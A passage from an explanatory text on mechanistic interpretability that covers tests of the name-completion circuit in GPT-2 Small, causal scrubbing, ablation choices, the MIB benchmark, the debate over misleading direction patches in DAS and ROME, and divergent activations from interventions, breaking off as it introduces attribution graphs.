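where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed. With both reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so John now led Mary by almost as much as Mary had led John. This is stronger evidence than a fall in performance, which many kinds of damage could cause, because the researchers had predicted the answer the model would switch to.

They traced the position signal back to the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Altering only the positions in these heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-Inhibition heads directly, while altering only the names had less than 8%.

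Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers when they removed all three Name Movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, including some that had contributed little before. The researchers suspect this results from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Like the spare postcode unit in the loan model, these heads show that a component can matter even if removing it changes almost nothing.

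### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit by ablating every head outside it. They replaced each of those heads' activations with its average over the three-name sentences, calculated separately for each sentence template. Averages over the original sentences would still have carried the information that a name was repeated, because all of those sentences repeat a name.

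In the table, M is the model, C is the circuit, F is the average logit difference, and K is any set of heads that the researchers remove.

| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | A gap of 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's 3.56 |
| Completeness | C and M stay close after both lose the same heads K, for every K | Gaps of up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | For each head in C, there is some K for which also removing that head changes F | A change of at least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

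Faithfulness here is narrower than causal faithfulness. It measures only how well the circuit performs, so the circuit could pass even if the descriptions of its heads were wrong.

Completeness is meant to detect backup components that an explanation leaves out. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one. Either one alone is faithful, but if the researcher names only the first and then removes it from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model still works. There are too many sets of heads to check them all, so Wang and colleagues tried removing random sets, whole groups, and sets built one head at a time to make the gap between the circuit's and the model's performance as large as possible. The circuit did well on the first two kinds, but on the third the gap reached 87% of the model's original logit difference. Those sets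 mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

The minimality result is also modest. Some Backup Name Movers made a difference only after the researchers removed all the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers, and even then the change was about 0.04.

The circuit did predict a weakness in the model. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then scored John above Mary 23% of the time. When they added an extra mention of John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

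All of these tests left the MLP layers running. Removing every MLP layer after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit covers the computation that moves information between words but leaves out what the MLP layers contribute.

### Causal scrubbing

A stricter test also checks whether each component represents what it is supposed to represent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced one in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022, the same year that a team mainly from Redwood published the circuit. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the target as the information present at every part of a model and how the model combines it.

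As in causal abstraction, the hypothesis consists of a small causal model and an alignment map. It implies that many activations are interchangeable, and the algorithm swaps as many of them as it can:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start at the network's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the output and matters according to the hypothesis, pick another random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value.
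3. For the parts that do not matter according to the hypothesis, take the activations from one further input, chosen entirely at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into each part that matters, with its newly picked input as the reference, until the process reaches the network's inputs.
5. Compute the output from this mixture of activations and compare it with the right answer for the original reference input.

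The scrubbed performance is the average over many reference inputs. If the hypothesis is right, this performance should be about as good as the network's ordinary performance. Redwood Research reported the result as a percentage of loss recovered, where loss measures how wrong the network's answers are.

Redwood Research first applied the test to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers hypothesized that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened.

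Suppose the reference string is "(())", which is balanced. The first two heads can take their activations from "())(()", which passes their check but closes a bracket too early. The third can take its activation from "(((", which never closes a bracket. Neither string is balanced, but if the hypothesis is correct, the network should still answer "balanced". Redwood Research then tested more detailed claims, such as that the first two heads get their information from an earlier head that calculates the proportion of opening brackets.

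The second application was to induction heads in a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. These heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text reaches "A" again, they raise the probability of "B". Redwood Research used scrubbing to revise the hypothesis step by step and reached a more precise account of how these heads work than earlier ablation studies had given. The broadest hypotheses pass easily because they permit few swaps, so a score means little without knowing how specific the hypothesis was.

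One of Wang and colleagues' experiments on the S-Inhibition heads is close to a single step of this test. Under the hypothesis that these heads carry only the position of the repeated name, their outputs should be interchangeable between sentences that have different names in the same places. But swapping them reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, or 69% of its original value. The hypothesis is therefore incomplete, which mean ablation of the heads outside the circuit could not have revealed.

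### Errors that cancel

Redwood Research acknowledges that scrubbing cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis. One reason is that the score is an average. Suppose a hypothesis wrongly treats two components as irrelevant, when one raises the logit difference by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. Scrubbing both leaves the average unchanged, so the hypothesis's score does not drop.

The name-completion circuit has components that oppose each other in this way. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler version with 13 heads, which left out the Negative and Backup Name Movers and a few minor heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it scored better on faithfulness. Removing the Negative Name Movers from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's, while removing backup heads lowers it. The simpler circuit's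 good score probably comes partly from these two omissions offsetting each other. The completeness test revealed the omissions when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but both circuits failed about equally badly under the hardest search.

Errors can also cancel between prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the full circuit's score on each prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

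### One circuit under different ablations

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in what they removed, what they replaced it with, and at which words they did so. Some also worked in reverse, starting from an altered sentence and restoring the circuit's original activations. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices for the name-completion circuit, its score changed considerably.

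| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word, ignoring the positions specified in the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin "John and Mary" rather than "Mary and John" | Higher |
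| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

The second effect was statistically significant for whole heads but not for connections.

The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 4.5 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues would add up the circuit's differences and the model's differences before dividing, and get 6 ÷ 7, or 86%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. A sentence on which the model barely separates the two names can produce an enormous percentage, because its denominator is near zero.

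Some of these choices are better than others. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of specific connections at specific words, so Miller and colleagues argue that the test should remove everything outside the circuit at that same level of detail. Under that test, the circuit's median score was well over 100%, so it separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. If Wang and colleagues had reported this figure instead of 87%, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different connections.

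### When zero and mean ablation disagree

For the replacement value, there is often no single right choice. An invented network with two components, A and B, shows why. On every name-completion sentence, A outputs 10, which signals that the next word should be a name. B outputs 4 when one name is repeated, and 0 on the three-name sentences. The network's logit difference is

max(0, A + B − 10)

so on an ordinary sentence it is 4.

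| Component ablated | Set to zero | Set to its average on three-name sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, 0 + 4 − 10) = 0 | max(0, 10 + 4 − 10) = 4 |
| B | max(0, 10 + 0 − 10) = 0 | max(0, 10 + 0 − 10) = 0 |

A circuit that contains only B therefore scores 0% under zero ablation and 100% under mean ablation. Zero ablation removes everything A contributes, including the constant signal that a name is due. Mean ablation removes only what varies between sentences, so it keeps that signal. Both scores are valid. Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation to find the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to find the one that determines which name, given that a name is coming.

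Miller and colleagues confirmed this with tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuit was known. In one of them, a connection carried only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, while swapping in the activation from another input leaves it intact. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and found that three automatic search methods, all of which swapped activations, failed to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues also used activation swapping to define the true circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

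Redwood Research prefers to swap in activations from other inputs, which is called resampling. The usual claim about a component is that it holds no information relevant to the task, and resampling tests this while keeping the activation realistic. Zero and mean ablation, by contrast, can produce activations that never normally occur. But resampling can also add misleading information. In another of Miller and colleagues' case studies, a larger model had to name an athlete's sport from three options. Resampling always drew on an athlete from a different sport, and the circuit scored 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. (The researchers who found that circuit had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this does not refute them.)

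*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal statistics to published circuits and reports that, for two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. Asiaee has since re-examined the name-completion circuit with confidence intervals.

### A benchmark for circuit-finding methods

If every study tests its own circuit in its own way, nobody can tell whether methods are improving. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses the same tasks, altered inputs and scoring for every method it compares. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a network stores a particular variable.

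Both tracks use name completion, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The second track adds questions about cities. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, along with a network trained to contain a known name-completion circuit. Researchers submit results to a public leaderboard. The final test uses private data, which for name completion includes names and objects absent from the public data.

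In the circuit track, the basic score for a circuit C in a network N is

*f* = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(N) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference between the right answer and the right answer for the altered input, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues calculate *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. They then draw a curve of *f* against size and take two measurements from it. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, and zero is best.

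The two measurements separate goals that earlier scores had mixed. A circuit that outperforms the whole model scores better on CPR and worse on CMD. CPR suits finding the components that help with a task, whereas CMD suits explaining everything the model does, including what the Negative Name Movers do. CMD also prevents one kind of cancellation. If *f* were 0.5 over half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1, as for a perfect copy of the model, but CMD would be 0.5. However, each circuit still gets a single value of *f*, so errors on individual prompts can cancel.

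The table gives some of the results for name completion. The last column shows how well each method ranked the connections of the known circuit, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
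| The same, with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching in several steps, along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching in several steps, along the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Making each patch separately takes far too long in a large model, so attribution patching uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once. The version that works in several steps along the inputs did best overall. Actually patching each connection did best on GPT-2 Small but did badly on Qwen-2.5 and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the computation required limited them to fewer examples. The method also measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are missing.

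The effect that Miller and colleagues described appears here too. On GPT-2 Small, attribution patching with mean ablation had a much worse CMD than the version with altered inputs, but was slightly better at finding the known circuit. The benchmark ablates with altered inputs, so it favours methods that search the same way, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

### Sparse autoencoder features and plain neurons

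The second track scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy on all tasks except name completion. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions from the proposed causal model. The other methods start from an existing set of units and learn which to swap. Mueller and colleagues tried this with plain neurons and with features from public sparse autoencoders. The table gives the accuracy for Gemma-2, averaged over layers.

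| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a colour question | 95% | 84% | 73% | 61% |
| Position of that answer in the list | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| A city's continent | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| A city's country | 57% | 53% | 49% | 49% |
| Whether to carry the one in a sum | 31% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

SAE features were generally no better than neurons, and often worse. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the researchers selected neurons and features with the same method and training signal. DAS's advantage is less surprising, since only DAS could fit its directions to the variable.

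This result does not settle the debate over MLP neurons, because the neurons here are mostly dimensions of the residual stream. It also covers only variables that the researchers specified in advance. SAEs might still be useful for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to look for, which the benchmark does not measure.

No method found the carrying variable in Gemma-2, where scores were at chance. The model may not carry the one at all, or it may store the variable in a form that these methods cannot detect. In Llama-3.1 there were faint signs of the variable, with DAS scoring 54%. Mueller and colleagues excluded all examples that a model answered wrongly, so the scores in this track apply only to examples it answered correctly.

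For name completion, they returned to the four S-Inhibition heads and tested whether the position and name signals could be separated. They fitted a linear formula like Wang and colleagues' and measured how far the model's logit difference was from the formula's predictions after each swap. The best division by whole heads assigned position to three heads and the name to the fourth. Learned directions within the heads did better, reducing the average squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. The signals can be partly separated, but the remaining errors are large for a logit difference that averages about 3.5.

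### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the results of several existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for name completion in GPT-2 Small, compared with 2.30 for the best earlier method. The same approach had a CMD of 0.03 on this task. The two scores must come from different circuits, because a curve with an average height of 2.43 could not stay that close to 1.

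Another team discarded connections whose effect changed from positive to negative between samples of the data. This method produced some of the best CMD scores, including 0.01 for name completion in Qwen-2.5. But on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, the method's CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best baseline. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall, because the ranking depends on the metric.

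In the other track, a single team extended DAS with non-linear steps. For Llama-3.1, its simpler version raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country, but did not improve accuracy for carrying the one. A more flexible version, with a small neural network added during training, did about equally well. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods like these can learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues' maps did on untrained networks. They call for more controls before anyone treats the higher scores as evidence of better explanations.

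## When the intervention misleads: patching a direction inside the network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction whose swap changes the output as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can succeed by switching on a pathway that is normally inactive. A successful swap therefore doesn't prove that the unaltered network uses that direction to produce its output.

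### An example with two numbers

To patch along a direction, a researcher measures how far the source and base activations extend along it, gives the base activation the source's value, and leaves everything at right angles unchanged. If *v* is a direction of length 1 and *p* is an activation's extent along it, then

patched state = base + (*p* of source − *p* of base) × *v*

Suppose a model's internal state is two numbers, (h1, h2), and its output is h2. Some concept, such as whether the input is a question, sets h1 to 1 or −1. The model encodes this concept but doesn't use it, since h2, and therefore the output, is 0 on every natural input.

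Now suppose the source state is (1, 0), the base state is (−1, 0), and the patch is along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The source's component along the diagonal is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Multiplying the direction by this difference gives (1, 1), and adding that to the base gives (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1. Swapping the source and base gives an output of −1, so the output now follows the source's concept perfectly.

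| Direction patched | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h2 alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both, separately | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the diagonal between h1 and h2 changes the output, although patching along either one alone does not. Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected, because no change to it can affect the output, and h2 dormant, because it could affect the output but does not vary on natural inputs. The diagonal patch takes the difference between the runs along h1 and adds half of it to h2. Other mixtures of the two would also have some effect, but they prove that an equal mixture has the largest, so a search that rewards changes in the output will tend towards it.

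### A direction in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the name-completion task. In GPT-2 Small, MLP layer 8 (counting from zero) sits between the S-Inhibition heads, which signal the order of the names, and the Name Movers, which read that signal. Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributed little, but Makelov's team still used DAS to look for a direction in it that carried the signal.

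They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They measured how much of the logit difference between the names the patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average. They also counted how often the model gave the wrong name.

| Part patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name given |
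|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP layer multiplies its 3,072 neuron activations by a matrix to produce 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations, the matrix's nullspace, have no effect on the layer's output. Removing the part of the DAS direction in the nullspace eliminated most of the patch's effect, which should not have happened if the layer carried the signal. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model choose the right name.

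The direction also had the same structure as the diagonal. Its disconnected part had length 0.65 and the remaining part, which could affect the output, had length 0.75, close to the 0.71 that each would have in an equal mixture. The disconnected part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the remaining part did.

Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This had an even larger effect on the logit difference, so the effect seems to depend more on the layer's position in the network than on anything the layer has learned. They expect to find such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components when one passes a signal to the other. The layer receives the signal as part of its input, so some combination of its neurons will vary with the signal, and its output matrix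 can write in almost any direction that later components read.

The direction in the residual stream did much better on this check. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Movers' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers add at the last word has to pass through it, so no signal can bypass the patch as it can bypass an MLP layer. The check is less exact there because every direction affects at least one later component, so they used the directions that don't affect the three Name Movers instead.

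### Locating a fact and editing it

In the second experiment, which tested factual recall, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and patched one direction in an MLP layer from "The Colosseum is in", which made the model answer "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the layer's whole activation had little effect. A researcher relying on the successful patch would have concluded that the layer stores the Eiffel Tower's location.

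Similar reasoning about location had guided methods for editing facts. One method, ROME, edits a fact by changing the output matrix of a single MLP layer. Its designers chose the layer with causal tracing, which first adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

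*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts where editing it will work. The study used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, where the editing method ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

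The second comparison is less decisive than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a noisy input, with four editing methods in all. Averaged over these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance. This left far more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

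Hase and colleagues still think that tracing shows where information about a fact flows. Editing, in their view, shows where one can override that information, and this may be possible at many layers, whether or not they hold the fact. Their tests covered only short English prompts about simple facts, and models no larger than GPT-J. Even so, the results suggest that a successful edit may add no evidence that researchers have located a behaviour, though they often use edits to confirm this.

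Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that a ROME edit does almost the same thing as a patch along a direction. The edit measures a layer's activation along one direction and adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion to the result. In a patch, the size of the addition also depends on the source run. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every editing score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 is complete success.

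An edit is allowed to change how the model works, so it isn't flawed if it activates a dormant pathway. But the edit's success doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and treats the phenomenon as a fact about the geometry of activations that interpretability methods ought to be able to discover. Activations vary with the input in many directions, including some that the next matrix ignores, and nothing requires a network to avoid this. A good description of how a network represents a concept may therefore include a disconnected part.

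They support this with a small network that Makelov and colleagues had invented themselves. It copies its input *x* to the output through three hidden units:

h1 = *x*, h2 = 0, h3 = *x*, output = 2h2 + h3

Both sides agree that h3 carries the signal and that patching it is legitimate. But the output also depends on h2, so the h3 direction lies partly in the nullspace. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching h3 gives an output of 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the nullspace part and patched along what was left, they got only 1.8, so the correct explanation failed the check.

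This calculation depends on whether the researcher rescales the remaining part to length 1, as the procedure of Makelov and colleagues implies. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but in this network it eliminates the loss, and the patch gives 5 again. However, the misleading direction, an equal mixture of h1 and h2, also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for h3. The check cannot single out the correct direction in this network with or without rescaling, because the output is a single number and removing the disconnected part reduces every direction to the same line. The check is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP layer has a 768-dimensional output.

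Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Patching the direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, whereas DAS had scored around 85% in the study of Alpaca's price comparisons. They interpret the low score as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also object to measuring the fall in the logit difference, because a large percentage fall can come from a tiny change in probability. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% and raises the other name's from 49.5% to 49.75%, it halves the logit difference without changing the answer.

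Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure in their original paper. Several heads signal which name comes first, so one component will rarely change the answer alone. Three components that each removed half of the logit difference could together change the answer. The example with 50.5% also starts from nearly even odds, whereas GPT-2 Small gives the right name odds of more than 25 to 1 on these sentences. A fall of 46.7% is therefore substantial, even though someone looking only at the changed answers would probably have dismissed the direction.

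The objection to the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need only make the model return one fixed answer, so many directions could succeed without revealing anything about how the model recalls facts. They would instead train a direction on many facts and test it on others. The name-completion experiment does not have this problem, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

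### What remains in dispute

The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 Small represents the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the DAS search, patching the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer about 70% of the time, but patching the MLP layer changed it only 4% of the time. They found that the signal came mainly from layer 8's attention heads acting together, since no single head had an effect on its own. The two groups disagree about what a successful patch in the MLP layer would mean.

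One can describe the same activations in another way, in which the diagonal is a real part of the computation. In the two-number model, let

g1 = (h1 + h2)/√2, g2 = (h2 − h1)/√2, output = (g1 + g2)/√2

On natural inputs, g1 and g2 both carry the concept with opposite signs, so their contributions cancel. Patching the diagonal changes g1 and leaves g2 alone, so the two no longer cancel. On this description, the patch has revealed two working parts that normally offset each other. Wu and colleagues compare the three-unit network to computing *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies the input in two different ways.

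Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible and that the "true" explanation of a network is hard to define. But they consider the description unlikely for GPT-2 Small because it would require nearly perfect cancellation, probably in many MLP layers at once. The random-weight test also counts against it, since a layer that has learned nothing is unlikely to contain two carefully balanced signals. A researcher would also have to mix activations from different components to treat the misleading direction as meaningful, as one can in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues think heads and MLP layers differ enough in function that explanations should keep them separate.

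On either description, someone could control the output through the diagonal. But in an ordinary run of the two-number model, the output is 0 whatever the concept is, so an explanation in which the diagonal carries the concept to the output is not causally faithful.

No single check is conclusive for a large network. Removing the disconnected part is useful when the later computation discards many dimensions but keeps many others. Patching the whole component can expose a suspicious result, but it could also hide two real signals that cancel. Testing on new sentences did not expose the misleading direction in GPT-2 Small. The test with random weights gave the clearest warning, because it showed that the search could succeed without any learned mechanism in the layer. A researcher can also compare patched activations with natural ones. In the two-number model, for example, the patched state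 (0, 1) never occurs without patching.

### Measuring divergent activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, made this comparison for three common interventions: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and applying the version of DAS used earlier on Alpaca. They call a patched state divergent if it falls outside the range of states the network reaches on natural inputs.

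The researchers measured the shift with the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the natural activations, treated as points, would have to move to match the patched ones. Two samples of natural activations also differ slightly, so the researchers used that difference as a baseline. All three interventions produced larger shifts than the baseline.

Some divergence is hard to avoid even when a patch copies only values that occur naturally. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that avoids this for every possible swap is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes.

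Whether the divergence matters depends on the claim. In the two-number model, both values in the patched state (0, 1) are unnatural. An h1 of 0 instead of 1 or −1 is harmless because the output ignores h1, but an h2 of 1 instead of 0 is harmful because it activates a pathway the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues generally count a change as harmless if the rest of the network behaves identically with and without it. Even then, the change could mislead someone trying to explain the individual steps inside that part of the network.

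They illustrate the harmful case with an invented classifier that has two classes, A and B, and two kinds of input in each. When a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the activations for class B, the classifier changes its answer to A for both kinds of input. For one kind, the new answer comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. The intervention has perfect accuracy, but half of the evidence comes from a mechanism that the classifier never uses on natural inputs.

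A divergent state can also behave normally in the test but cause a different answer in another context. Grant and colleagues extended the classifier so that, after the same patch, a change in context produced a third answer earlier than it would have naturally. They accept that testing every context to rule this out is not feasible. They recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far they shift the activations.

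### Training interventions to stay closer to natural states

To reduce the shift, Grant and colleagues add a second goal to DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations from inputs that already have the variable values the patched state should have. They then penalize the patched activation for differing from this average in position or direction. A weight sets how much this penalty counts relative to the original goal of changing the output correctly.

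In the two-number model, the target for a concept value of 1 would be (1, 0). Patching along the diagonal produces (0, 1), which is far from the target. Patching h1 produces the target exactly but leaves the output at 0. No direction both reaches the target and changes the output, which would show the researcher that the model does not pass the concept to its output.

On the price-comparison task, a small penalty weight reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. A modified penalty that applies only to the directions that stand for variables gave a larger improvement. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and ten classes. Ordinary DAS training gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along those dimensions, and the penalty alone reduced it to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases.

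Grant and colleagues also trained the alignment on some of the artificial classes and tested it on others spaced differently. The penalty improved results on the new classes, and alignments with more divergence in training tended to do worse. This suggests that staying near natural states can improve an explanation's predictions, but the evidence comes from one very simple setting. The researchers warn that the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful shifts, and that even a small shift could activate a hidden pathway.

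The opposite approach is to train the model so that the altered states become familiar. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that most methods explain models that were not trained to make the explanation a valid way to intervene on them. They propose training models to meet the conditions for a faithful explanation. On this view, removing a word to measure its importance is valid only if the model has learned to handle missing words.

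Steerling-8B, a model from Madsen and colleagues, learns to restore words masked at random during training. A researcher can therefore mask a word at any position without giving the model a kind of input it has never seen. Training on deletions had served the same purpose for smaller text classifiers. Steerling-8B also passes much of its prediction through a layer of labelled concepts, which researchers can strengthen or suppress. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

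Applied as a general rule, this condition would exclude most of the patching experiments on GPT-2 and other finished models, including those that correctly predicted new behaviour. Training on masked words also covers only one kind of intervention. It does not ensure that the model was trained on every combination of concept values a researcher might set, and a combination missing from training could still activate a hidden pathway.

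### Mechanisms that natural inputs rarely activate

Keeping interventions close to natural states can mislead too, by missing pathways that only rare inputs use. In the two-number model, the claim that h2 is always 0 rests on the inputs that someone has tried. If one prompt in a million set h2 to 1, the pathway would be a real part of the model's behaviour, but a sample of 1,000 prompts would have only about a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt. A method that avoided unfamiliar values of h2 would also miss the pathway.

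Interventions can trigger behaviour that ordinary sentences do not, as when GPT-2 Small's Backup Name Movers stand in for heads that a researcher has removed. Makelov and colleagues cite similar behaviour in larger models. Grant and colleagues note that some tests create divergent states on purpose, to find out whether a circuit is complete. A researcher may also want to push an apparently irrelevant direction to extreme values to check that it is irrelevant.

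Relying on natural states also limits which variables a researcher can separate. The penalty that Grant and colleagues use needs natural examples of every combination a swap is meant to produce. The coloured-digit pictures, for example, provide no natural target that combines one digit's shape with another's hue, and researchers need that combination to tell the two explanations apart.

How far a patch should move the network from its natural states therefore depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is about how a model answers ordinary prompts, a result that depends on unfamiliar states is weak evidence, and the researcher needs to show that the same pathway operates without the patch. But unfamiliar states provide the most relevant tests of a claim that an explanation is complete, or that a model has no other way to produce some behaviour. When an unnatural patch reveals a pathway,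 the researcher can look for an input that activates it in an unaltered run. Finding one would show that the pathway is part of the model's own behaviour, but failing to find one would leave the question open.

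## Reading Claude's internal states: attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders

Most of the patching experiments so far began with a hypothesis about what the network might be doing, but researchers who find a large model behaving oddly often have none. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published two methods that generate explanations for individual prompts. An attribution graph is a diagram of how readable features lead from the prompt to the output, and researchers check it by changing those features in the model. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short text about a single activation. Its training rewards texts from which a second network can rebuild the activation, but doesn't test whether those texts predict what the model will do.

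### A replacement model made of readable features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build attribution graphs from a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a single activation, a transcoder imitates a computation. Its features read what goes into the model's MLP layers and predict what comes out. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Training minimizes

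loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

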